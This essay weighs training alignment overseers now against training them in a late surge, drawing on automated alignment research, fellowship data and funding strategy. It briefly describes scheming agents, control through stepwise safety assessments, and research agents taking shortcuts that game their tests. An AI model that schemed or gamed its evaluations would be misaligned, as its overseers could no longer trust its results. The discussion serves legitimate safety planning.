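# Should alignment researchers be trained now or in a late surge?

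## What is the dispute about?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to detect when they don't. Much of it resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers build situations likely to make a model lie or cheat, change its training, examine its internal computations, and check whether any improvement holds in new situations. Another part is closer to philosophy or forecasting, because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can run the experiments that would settle its questions. The field is young and has few experts.

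Several AI companies plan to have AI systems do most alignment research, with people directing and judging it. The dispute is about when to train those people. One side wants funders and companies to pay for mentorship and research training now, because it believes good judges of research take years to develop. The other side expects AI tutoring and fast hiring to supply them when they are needed, and would save the money until then.

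### The plan to automate the research

OpenAI published an early version of the plan in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

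The reasoning is mostly about speed. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that if AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time. He also thinks people used to focus wrongly on how hard it would be for humans alone to align a superintelligence. A system that matches the best human alignment researchers is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, and whoever had one could use many copies of it to do the remaining work.

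This is usually called automated alignment research, meaning alignment research in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers used to do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how it might run before criticising it. Developers start with an AI agent that they have confirmed is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Copies of that agent work alongside people to study the next, slightly more capable agent. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new agent. It then helps assess its own successor, and people delegate more of the work at each round.

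Parts of this already work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising machines smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as the same model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, and they reached 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000.

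In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents of this kind could also reduce ten alignment failures while largely preserving a model's general ability. Existing tests could measure all ten. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, which has no such tests.

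### Crunch time

Crunch time is the expected period after AI begins to greatly speed up AI research and before its risks become unmanageable. Ajeya Cotra gave the fullest recent account in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. In 2024 she led technical safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She describes one or more AI companies finding that AI has automated nearly all of their research and development. Progress that people had expected to take ten or twenty years might then take one or two, or even six months. The first AI systems in this period may not be very dangerous, but they would already be excellent researchers. Cotra wants society to use as much of their labour as it can to protect against their successors.

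Her plan openly assumes that there will be a period when AI is good enough to transform safety research and people can still control it. It also assumes that people can notice this period coming, and that it will last at least six months or a year even if nobody makes a drastic effort to slow things down. If a system instead became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, the plan would not work, and neither would any other scheme for training people at the last moment. The plan could also fail if AI became superb at AI research while it was still poor at everything else, because people would have a warning but AI could not help them with safety research.

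Estimates of the period's length vary. *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a few months to a few years. Cotra treats about 12 months as the default and would like the world to stretch it to ten years or more. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the forecast that most alignment work will fall within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity, so smarter models alone will not bring the expected burst of progress.

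The start date is just as uncertain. In 2025 Cotra guessed that systems able to beat the best human experts at any remote computer job would probably arrive in the early 2030s. OpenAI has a less sweeping but earlier target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had its automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If the March 2028 date holds, somebody who begins learning to oversee automated researchers in December 2026 has about fifteen months before they arrive.

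### Where people come in

An overseer is a person who sets the direction of automated alignment research and judges whether to trust its results. The job changes as automation proceeds. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people choose the targets, decide how far an experimental result generalises, watch for models that improve a measure without improving the thing it measures, and assemble the evidence into a safety assessment. Later, the agents invent whole lines of research and increasingly draft the assessments too, while people steer, allocate resources and evaluate the results, much as a funding body does.

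The weak-to-strong experiment is a small example of the early stage. Wen and colleagues picked the problem, built the tests and removed patterns in the data that would have let the agents cheat. They gave each agent a different starting direction, and the agents progressed faster and reached a higher final score than when all of them started undirected. They also caught the agents taking shortcuts, such as exploiting the fact that the most common answer to a maths problem is often right. When they tried one of the best methods in Anthropic's production training, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. A reader could not have learned any of this from the score of 0.97 alone. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise.

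OpenAI describes a similar division of labour across the company, in which people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief executive and chief researcher, expect people to keep part of this role. In a post covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they name "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people.

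The number of overseers could limit the plan because agents are cheaper to add than people. An hour of one agent's work cost Wen and colleagues about $22, and they imagine thousands running in parallel. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people would slow the work down if they checked everything, but would give the agents the power to take over if they stopped checking without good reason to trust them. Carlsmith offers a partial solution in which the research continues without waiting for approval, while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This would probably take fewer people, but it would depend more on each person's ability to recognise a problem.

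Extra recruits do not help if none of them can tell good work from bad. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* recalls that people in 2021 were confused about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about AI takeoff speeds, meaning how abruptly AI would move far beyond human ability. Research by AI may read like that debate, with reasonable points throughout and no way for readers to tell which are correct.

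Overseers may not be the scarcest resource, however. Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies under competitive pressure never redirect much AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able AI workers might put 100 of them on safety, she suggests, and a small staff could oversee those 100.

### The two positions and the ground between them

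The position for training now, in its pure form, holds that overseers take years to develop. Research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and to tell strong evidence from weak without constant guidance, comes from doing research under people who already have it, and nobody can acquire it in the month when it becomes urgent. On this view, funders should widen the talent pipeline today by expanding the courses, fellowships, mentorship and first jobs through which people become alignment researchers. The 2021 post, an early statement of this attitude, argues that if most alignment work will happen in the last few years, the job until then is to equip whoever will do it. Its suggestions range from learning the relevant fields in advance to practising how to stay sane under intense pressure.

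The alternative is surge training, which means recruiting and training many people quickly at or just before crunch time, with AI tutoring as a main tool. In its pure form, this position holds that money spent on trainees now buys little, because the tutors will be much better later and recruits will be able to learn on the systems they have to judge. Saving the money also keeps other options open, such as paying for AI labour instead of human salaries, as Cotra has proposed for foundations.

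Both camps can start from the same premise. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports a common saying that "most of the relevant AI-safety work will be done at crunch time" and that present work is marginal, and suggests that people who say this may lack ideas. If they are right, though, one person will conclude that we should prepare people now, and another that we should wait. They disagree about whether preparation done now will still be useful then. The 2021 post concedes something to its opponents here, because it expected final crunch time to involve far more tinkering on real systems than the abstract theory that then made up most of the field. The experiments of 2026 are of that kind, and someone trained only in the theory would have had a lot to relearn.

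The two approaches can also be combined. Funders could train a small group of senior researchers now and add many more people in a late surge, so that the newcomers have someone to learn from and someone who can overrule them. Or they could train people now only in the skills AI will learn last. Cotra's general advice to 80,000 Hours leans this way. She suggests using the present for things that inherently take a long time to set up, and for whatever AI systems will be comparatively worst at when the time comes. Her examples are physical infrastructure, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, and public consensus, so applying her advice to overseers is an extension of it.

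A comment on *How do we prepare for final crunch time* proposed a cheaper option, a network of people with other careers who would switch to alignment once somebody declared crunch time. The discussion also raised a problem with any surge. Unless people agree beforehand on who makes the declaration and based on what signs, the argument over whether to begin could use up much of the time available.

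### Three questions that people run together

Whether the plan will need human overseers at all depends mainly on AI. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, is fairly relaxed about this in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, and he observes that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their alignment research time on decisions of taste. He thinks special training examples or a great many attempts could make up for models' lack of taste. He also mentions an informal poll in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools. This suggests that the tools already replace some labour, but the poll doesn't show whose labour they replace.

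The point about time is weaker than it looks, because a task that takes only a few hours can still determine whether the remaining hours of work were worthwhile. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Better evidence would be which mistakes agents still make without a person, and how often people catch them.

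How fast people can learn the job is a separate question from how many the plan needs, since even a handful of people could take a long time to train. The relevant evidence includes the careers of past trainees, trials of AI tutors, and emergencies in which institutions trained large numbers of people quickly. One limit is lead time, the time between deciding to train someone and that person being able to work without close supervision. Another is absorption capacity, the number of newcomers an organization can make productive in a given time. A company that hires two hundred quick learners may still have too few people to supervise them.

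Much also depends on what counts as being trained. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used a human comparison group of 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure, and it cautions that even they may not represent the strongest researchers. The shortest forecasts of crunch time are under a year, so if they are right, a surge would have to bring people to that level in less time.

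The dispute is also about whether money does more good now or later. Even if overseers are indispensable and take three years to train, a funder who felt sure that crunch time was eight years away could wait for five of them. And even if the job takes only three months to learn, paying for trainees today might be worthwhile because they would do useful research in the meantime. The choice therefore depends on when crunch time will come, how uncertain that date is, what existing programmes cost and produce, and what else the same money could buy. Carlsmith lists staff separately from money among the resources that could fall short even after AI can do the research well. Much of the disagreement is about how easily a funder could turn money into capable staff at that point.

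## What does investing now consist of, and what has it produced?

Funders already pay to train researchers on a fair scale, mostly through short fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, making them harder to get into than Ivy League universities, yet many still leave places unfilled.

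The total is a projection, and it combines remote mentoring schemes with full-time programmes in Berkeley and London. Someone who completes two fellowships in a year probably appears twice. It also counts people who finish a programme but never get a job in the field.

### From a first course to a first job

Newcomers often begin in a university reading group or on an online course from BlueDot Impact. Some then take ARENA, a bootcamp in machine-learning skills, or join SPAR, a remote programme that gives them a mentor and a first research project. The next stage is a full-time fellowship, which lasts a few months and sometimes leads to a funded extension. The final stage is a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute.

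Few people seem to go through the full sequence of fellowships. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine later-stage fellowships. Only 12% listed an earlier fellowship, although people may leave less prestigious ones off their profiles. About 11% did another fellowship afterwards, which Clay thinks is inefficient. One reader replied that some career changes may take six months instead of three.

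MATS is the best documented of these programmes, but there are several others. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. One fellow, who wrote *Talent Constraints*, spent six months on it full-time, in a track for people who build programmes instead of doing research, and can't imagine entering that work from outside without something similar. Anthropic has its own fellowship, and its researchers also mentor at MATS. A doctorate is a slower route. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who took a master's and started a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

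### How MATS trains a researcher

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, then graded the rest on research skills, technical execution and soft skills. This left 804 people, who applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made 126 offers.

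That is an acceptance rate of 5.7%, so the best-known fellowship is not among those that accept under 3% of applicants. Acceptance rates depend as much on how many people apply as on how good the fellows are. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, according to Kairos (2026), which runs it. Many more applications now seem weak, but there are also more strong ones.

MATS has also checked how well it selects applicants, with mixed results. In MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026), the model's grades helped predict which applicants the mentors would rank. But among 87 applicants who also took a work test designed by Anthropic, the correlation between grades and test results was only 0.05. Those 87 were already a select group, which tends to weaken any correlation. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) found that application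 information from three earlier cohorts explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. MATS concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

MATS organises the fellowship around its mentors' research agendas. In one large group of mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some out for about a week, state their preferences, and from the second week work on a project under the person who proposed it. The programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally at 40 hours a week. Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who tracks the project and helps when it gets stuck. They usually write a research plan halfway through and present their results at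 a closing symposium.

Fellows get only an hour of teaching a week, and they evidently learn a lot from each other. When MATS (2024) surveyed its alumni, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The least helpful mentors generally had little time or little mentoring experience.

About two weeks after the main programme, fellows who have shown promise can start a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, in which they work more independently but keep a mentor. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of applicants to the extension, and says roughly three quarters of all fellows continue. Most fellows therefore train for nine to fifteen months, which is a better figure to compare with a crash course than the advertised 10 to 12 weeks.

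In a November 2025 fundraising appeal, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, excluding the organisation's fixed costs. That figure is now out of date, because the $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing that MATS offers each fellow in the winter 2027 cohort total $43,200 before housing, food and travel.

MATS used to run two cohorts a year, but it added a third, which ran for ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December (MATS, 2026). If all three took 120 people, as the summer one did, MATS would train 360 a year, less than a fifth of the number expected to finish research fellowships in 2026. MATS has also launched a Residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with an ambitious agenda of their own (MATS, 2026), which Kidd had earlier described as a residency for senior researchers. The Residency is the closest MATS comes to training overseers, because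 one of its suggested subjects is how to maintain oversight of AI systems that exceed humans' ability to review them.

### What became of the fellows

Kidd's appeal also reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety, and that 10% have founded safety organisations or teams. The MATS website now gives 75% for alumni from before 2026, but the drop may only reflect recent alumni who were still looking for work. The site also reports more than 215 research publications in four years. Clay's rough check of alumni from the nine fellowships also found about 80% working in AI safety, but he judged by eye who counted and asks readers to treat the result as directional.

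Such percentages depend heavily on who replies and what counts as staying in the field. MATS doesn't explain in the appeal how it arrived at 80%, but its 2024 survey shows how uncertain such figures can be. Seventy-two people replied, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, a figure that includes 29% who were doing research independently and may not have had a stable job. The true share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 36%, if nobody who didn't reply was still in the field, to 90%, if all of them were.

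There is some sign that people who leave alignment are less likely to reply. The 2024 respondents included about 35 people with jobs or internships in alignment and one working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter from MATS cited longer-run career data with a ratio of only eight to one. Later cohorts and job changes could explain part of the gap. Some critics in that discussion also attribute the founding of the leading AI companies to earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI. Bergal replies that anyone who does so should also credit those efforts with the whole movement to reduce AI risks.

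Early results for a single cohort are good, but weaker than the headline figure. MATS reported that 61% of the fellows who took its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. By December 2024, 22% were doing a PhD and 17% had not found employment. Three quarters had published something, counting blog posts and code.

None of this shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. MATS selects people who already have research ability and an interest in the subject, and some of them would have entered the field without it. The best evidence so far comes from surveys of the participants. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars how they might otherwise have spent the winter, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% mentioned it with one, and 21% mentioned working at a technology company on something else. People could give several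 answers, so at most 37% thought they might have done independent alignment research anyway. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this number is hard to use because it combines the two answers. More concretely, 10% estimated that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months.

Kidd argues that MATS participants should be compared with junior researchers who apply for a grant, move to a city where others do alignment research, and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That seems right for the keenest applicants. Much of what MATS gives them is speed and a reliable introduction to a mentor, and the value of these depends on how soon crunch time comes.

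In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people, most of them working on catastrophic risks or likely to, and asked for the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, and only six people named MATS, which was then young. Bergal warns that some respondents came through these same organisations, and that people may have thought of them because their funder ran the survey. Even with a large discount for this, the survey is decent evidence that early contact changes what people work on. It is much weaker evidence about whether a fellowship makes somebody a good judge of research.

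MATS asked alumni about this more directly in 2025, and 123 replied. Of these, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor (MATS, 2026). MATS's summary emphasises connections and credentials over skills, although skills were the most common answer. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect because engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond. This mix of benefits matters for the dispute over timing because a good reference may get somebody hired to oversee automated research, but it won't help them notice that a result is wrong.

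MATS could run a better test with data it already has. If choosing among strong applicants is largely guesswork, the 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026 probably resemble many of the 126 who got offers. Comparing the two groups after a couple of years would give a reasonable estimate of what the programme adds, as long as MATS recorded who on the list got in later. The results would not arrive until 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

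### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and supporting people and organisations) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and in August it committed about as much as in all of 2025. Other funders are smaller but growing. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to the field in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation began making grants in 2026.

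Coefficient Giving is speeding up partly because organisations need calendar time to expand, hire and plan, so it values money they receive today above money they receive in two years. This is the argument for training researchers now, applied to institutions. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money well.

The amount spent on training is harder to establish. Bergal's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, but it also funds conferences, career advice, videos and workshops, and some of its work lies outside AI. The fellowships are fairly cheap. At Kidd's price per fellow, 120 more MATS fellows would cost about $4.9 million, or 1.4% of the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to its AI portfolio that year.

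The largest recent grants have gone to organisations that employ researchers. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and the foundation's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Kairos received $50 million for two years, one of the foundation's largest commitments to AI safety fieldbuilding. So investing now increasingly means funding jobs in which people can learn, as well as the courses that lead to those jobs.

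The foundation also finds it hard to spend money fast enough. *Talent Constraints* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that without such people the money usually goes unspent. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. This is a problem for anyone who plans to save the money for a late surge, because a surge would also need experienced grantmakers, and they would have to work faster than they do now.

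### From how many people to which people

Leaders in the field mostly agree that people are scarcer than money. In memos for a 2026 summit on existential risk, attendees broadly described talent as the binding constraint on AI safety, though they did not necessarily mean technical researchers. In a February 2026 survey answered by 59 attendees, only 15% chose technical safety research as an area that most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth out of fourteen. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. The organisers had invited people with a broadly shared outlook, so the answers don't represent everyone who works on these risks. The group's median estimate was a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate more than 90% of jobs by 2033, which would leave time to train quite a few people.

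Kairos changed its strategy because of this. It had spent its first year and a half on programmes that can add participants cheaply, and it has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core safety organisations after attending them. In February 2026 it decided to broaden its work. In April it argued that generalists, the people who manage programmes, run operations and start organisations, had replaced researchers as the field's biggest talent gap. It then launched the Generator Residency with Constellation to train generalists, and MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders. Kairos grew from three staff in January to twelve.

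*Talent Constraints* broadly supports the diagnosis. Openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants but almost nobody the organisation wants to hire, partly because employers look for people who already know the field. Some readers of the review doubted the shortage is real. One pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and suggested AI safety organisations may be looking in the wrong places. If the objection is right, the quickest remedy is to recruit experienced organisers from elsewhere and teach them about AI, which is a kind of surge training.

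The field is short of overseers as well as generalists. *Talent Constraints* finds plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to guide them, and MATS heard the same in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. A generalist may be able to double the size of a research group without being able to tell whether its results are sound. Both shortages weaken the case for simply adding more entry-level places, which is what "training now" would have meant a few years ago.

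Some people would cut back the early stages. A commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems in research ability. Others replied that newcomers can use the same systems to catch up, and that some university students have begun doing useful work in under a year. Coefficient Giving is also backing people who need no research training. It gave an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

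Kairos has become more optimistic about beginners. When it started in 2024, it estimated that its best participants took one to three years to have an impact, and worried that this would be too slow. It now estimates five to nine months. The estimate covers only the most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR, and having an impact is a lower bar than working without close supervision. Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency, since more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety immediately.

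Kairos takes this as a reason to support more beginners now, because they can contribute even if crunch time comes soon. But someone could use the same number to argue for waiting. If good recruits become useful within nine months mainly because the danger feels close, a funder who waits until it feels even closer may find plenty of people willing to learn quickly.

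## What is the case for waiting?

The case for waiting comes from people who were mostly answering other questions, such as how a foundation should invest or which research tasks AI will take over next. Several of their arguments are strong, but most of these people also recommend doing something in the meantime. Nobody appears to have argued in print that the field should train no overseers now and rely entirely on a surge.

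### Saving the money for AI labour

Ajeya Cotra makes the most practical case for waiting. She told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people's salaries. She thinks AI might do the work better than most of those people in a few years, and that the foundation should then spend most of its money on API credits (prepaid use of a company's model) or on renting chips. She suggests tracking this spending separately and repeatedly testing which of the grantees' work AI can do. If AI proved especially good at mathematics, she would consider moving technical grants towards mathematical research.

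Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* goes further. In this 2026 podcast, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss research that was still at an early stage. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Crunch time is roughly its opening phase. MacAskill and Davidson think markets haven't priced in an intelligence explosion, so a philanthropist who expects one could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. The philanthropist would then spend most of it during the explosion. By then AI could do the work of employees, so hiring would no longer slow organisations' expansion.

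Waiting looks good if we count only hours of labour. If the roughly $43,000 that MATS offers each fellow grew tenfold, it would buy almost 20,000 hours of AI labour at the price in the weak-to-strong experiment, while a person works about 2,000 hours a year. But someone would have to direct that labour and judge the results, and the fellow might have been training to do that job.

AI labour could also become much more expensive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relays an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a chip running a human-level AI engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the going rate when Patel wrote. At that price, a donor whose investments had grown tenfold could rent fewer chips than before, though each would do better work. Patel expects prices to fall again once robots make chips cheap to produce, but that would probably come too late for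 crunch time.

Cotra suggests that a foundation could prepare for this problem by owning chips, which it would rent out in ordinary times and take back for crunch time, or by buying shares in Nvidia and other companies that would profit from the shortage. Neither helps if the leading AI company keeps its best models to itself, and a foundation with its own chips would still need a deal to run the latest models on them. She guesses that the leading companies will be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins and will still compete for customers, but the gaps may widen after that. An outside funder may therefore be able to buy the best AI labour only near the start of crunch time, and would need a plan before then.

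The plan would also need staff. Cotra worries that AI could become excellent at technical safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking. The foundation would then have to spend enormous sums with roughly its usual number of people, under a process where a junior employee's proposal normally goes through up to four layers of approval. She says explicitly that nobody should put off all work until crunch time.

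MacAskill's argument has drawn sharper criticism. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) points out that other donors will get richer too, because many of them already hold shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year with $1 billion. After a tenfold gain the donor would have $10 billion, but other donors might be giving a trillion dollars a year, so the donor's share would be about 1%. A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund suggests 30 to 50%.

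Part of this disagreement is about what the money is for. A commenter on the reply quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and calls the advice to save "bonkers". Mowshowitz thinks that by the time the money is spent, we will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N answered that MacAskill expects some futures in which humanity survives to be far better than others, so he puts more weight on reaching the best of them than on preventing extinction. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), which he wrote with Mia Taylor, returns to the subject and also discusses challenges beyond AI takeover. A funder who mainly worries about whether alignment will work has less reason to save.

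A funder who agrees with MacAskill could still pay for training, because it is cheap. He thinks there are good opportunities today worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and stipends and computing for 360 MATS fellows would cost about $16 million. MacAskill also told Forethought that the argument for waiting might fail if scaling up philanthropy depends on learning from real-world results one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. He and Davidson think the argument is much weaker for small donors.

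A rough estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for philanthropists, also favours paying for people. He values a good safety researcher's work at something like $10 million of extra donations a year, depending heavily on the person. He warns that newcomers tend to add much less than the average, but even a hundredth of the $10 million would be $100,000 a year, more than twice the $43,000. This supports training only if the money produces an additional researcher, and the evidence on fellowships is weakest on that point.

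Before the current boom, some work on when to spend favoured a "patient philanthropist", who values distant benefits nearly as much as immediate ones and so invests now to give more later. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled the choice for AI specifically and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now.

### Waiting for the systems that matter

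The forum post *Slowing AI* notes that people often say time will be worth more in crunch time, and asks why. The best answer is that the dangerous systems will exist by then. Researchers today have to use stand-ins. For example, they may train a model to deceive and check whether they can detect the deception, without knowing how closely that model resembles one that learned to deceive by itself. Later they could test the actual safeguards on the actual model. Some people in the field think 90% of the real work will happen between the day a company trains its first model capable of catastrophe and the day it starts using that model internally. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued more generally that late work is better informed.

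If that is right, researchers' time will be extremely scarce during those weeks or months. The company would lose revenue, and perhaps its lead, with every day of delay, and it might give only its own safety staff access to the model. It could then be worth spending months now to save days later. Even from a crude experiment, a team can learn which method to try first and come away with working tools. It can also learn who is good at what, including whether the person in charge of attacking the safeguards has a talent for it, before time is short.

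People who practice on stand-ins can draw confident conclusions that turn out to be false of the real system, and they may then do more harm than people who start with no preconceptions. This seems to me a reason to teach researchers how weak the experiments are rather than to leave them untrained.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two models for judging whether expertise built now will still matter. In the additive model, total progress is the human contribution plus the AI contribution. If people contribute 1 unit and AI contributes 99, doubling the human contribution raises the total from 100 to 101, so there is little point in training anybody. In the multiplicative model, human understanding determines how much people can get out of the AI, so doubling it doubles the total. The post suggests that, on this model, research experience gained today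 could be worth ten times as much in crunch time.

One commenter there doubts that supervising AI the way a professor supervises graduate students will be a bottleneck for long. The commenter recommends working instead on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, because these would let companies safely use stronger models on every problem. This is about as close as anybody comes to arguing that expertise built now won't matter, but the commenter is still recommending research now, on a different subject.

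Another commenter found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because otherwise they couldn't spot the convincing wrong answers. The models have improved a great deal since that 2025 discussion. The weak-to-strong experiment gives the multiplicative model some newer support, since human direction improved the agents' results, but choosing nine starting directions doesn't take many experts.

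### Skills with a short shelf life

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Africa, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of current training. It divides alignment research into four kinds of work. Specified execution means carrying out a task that is already defined, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model. Open-ended technical work includes designing a new test, such as one for whether a model flatters its users. Formalisation turns a vague worry into a precise question, such as what would count as deceptive alignment. Strategic judgement means deciding which directions to pursue and how far to trust a model.

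In March 2026 Africa expected AI to take over nearly all execution of specified tasks in alignment research within 6 to 12 months. He relied partly on estimates by METR, which tests AI systems, of the longest tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The best systems had reached about 14.5 hours, though Africa suspected this was too high. At the recent rate of improvement they would reach four or five days by April 2027. He concludes that the field should stop funding people mainly to implement experiments. OpenAI's announcement of its research intern in September fits his forecast.

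This counts against bootcamps that mainly teach people to build and run experiments. A fellow who starts at MATS in early 2027 and takes the extension will probably finish between late 2027 and spring 2028. If Africa is right, AI will have been doing most of the specified work for at least six months by then.

But Africa wants to spend more on people, provided they have good research taste. He expects AI to help with formalisation as a sparring partner, perhaps doubling what a researcher can do, but not to replace human judgement about it within 18 months. Good direction becomes more valuable as execution gets easier, so he would spend heavily on researchers with taste and on tools that let them do more. He has low confidence in his advice to hire many such people, and calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin".

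Africa's forecast covers the eighteen months from March 2026 to September 2027, so somebody who starts training now would finish at about the time it ends. He also allows that taste may turn out to be ordinary reasoning plus a great deal of search, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly. His argument therefore best supports training people who already have good judgement or are close to it, through a residency for senior researchers rather than another bootcamp for beginners. But people may develop taste by running experiments, so a programme that drops the experiments might need another way to teach it.

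### Recruiting people who are already experienced

A funder could also wait and hire people from other fields when they are needed, instead of training beginners. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, argues for recruiting people in mid-career. It says they already have valuable skills and could learn AI safety reasonably well from about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. The proposal is modelled on Praxis, an event for champion debaters. Its organisers used competition results to choose whom to invite, gave them some reading and two days of talks and discussion, and are now helping those who are interested apply for positions. The post also proposes grants to pay for the career change and a service that matches newcomers with co-founders or advisers.

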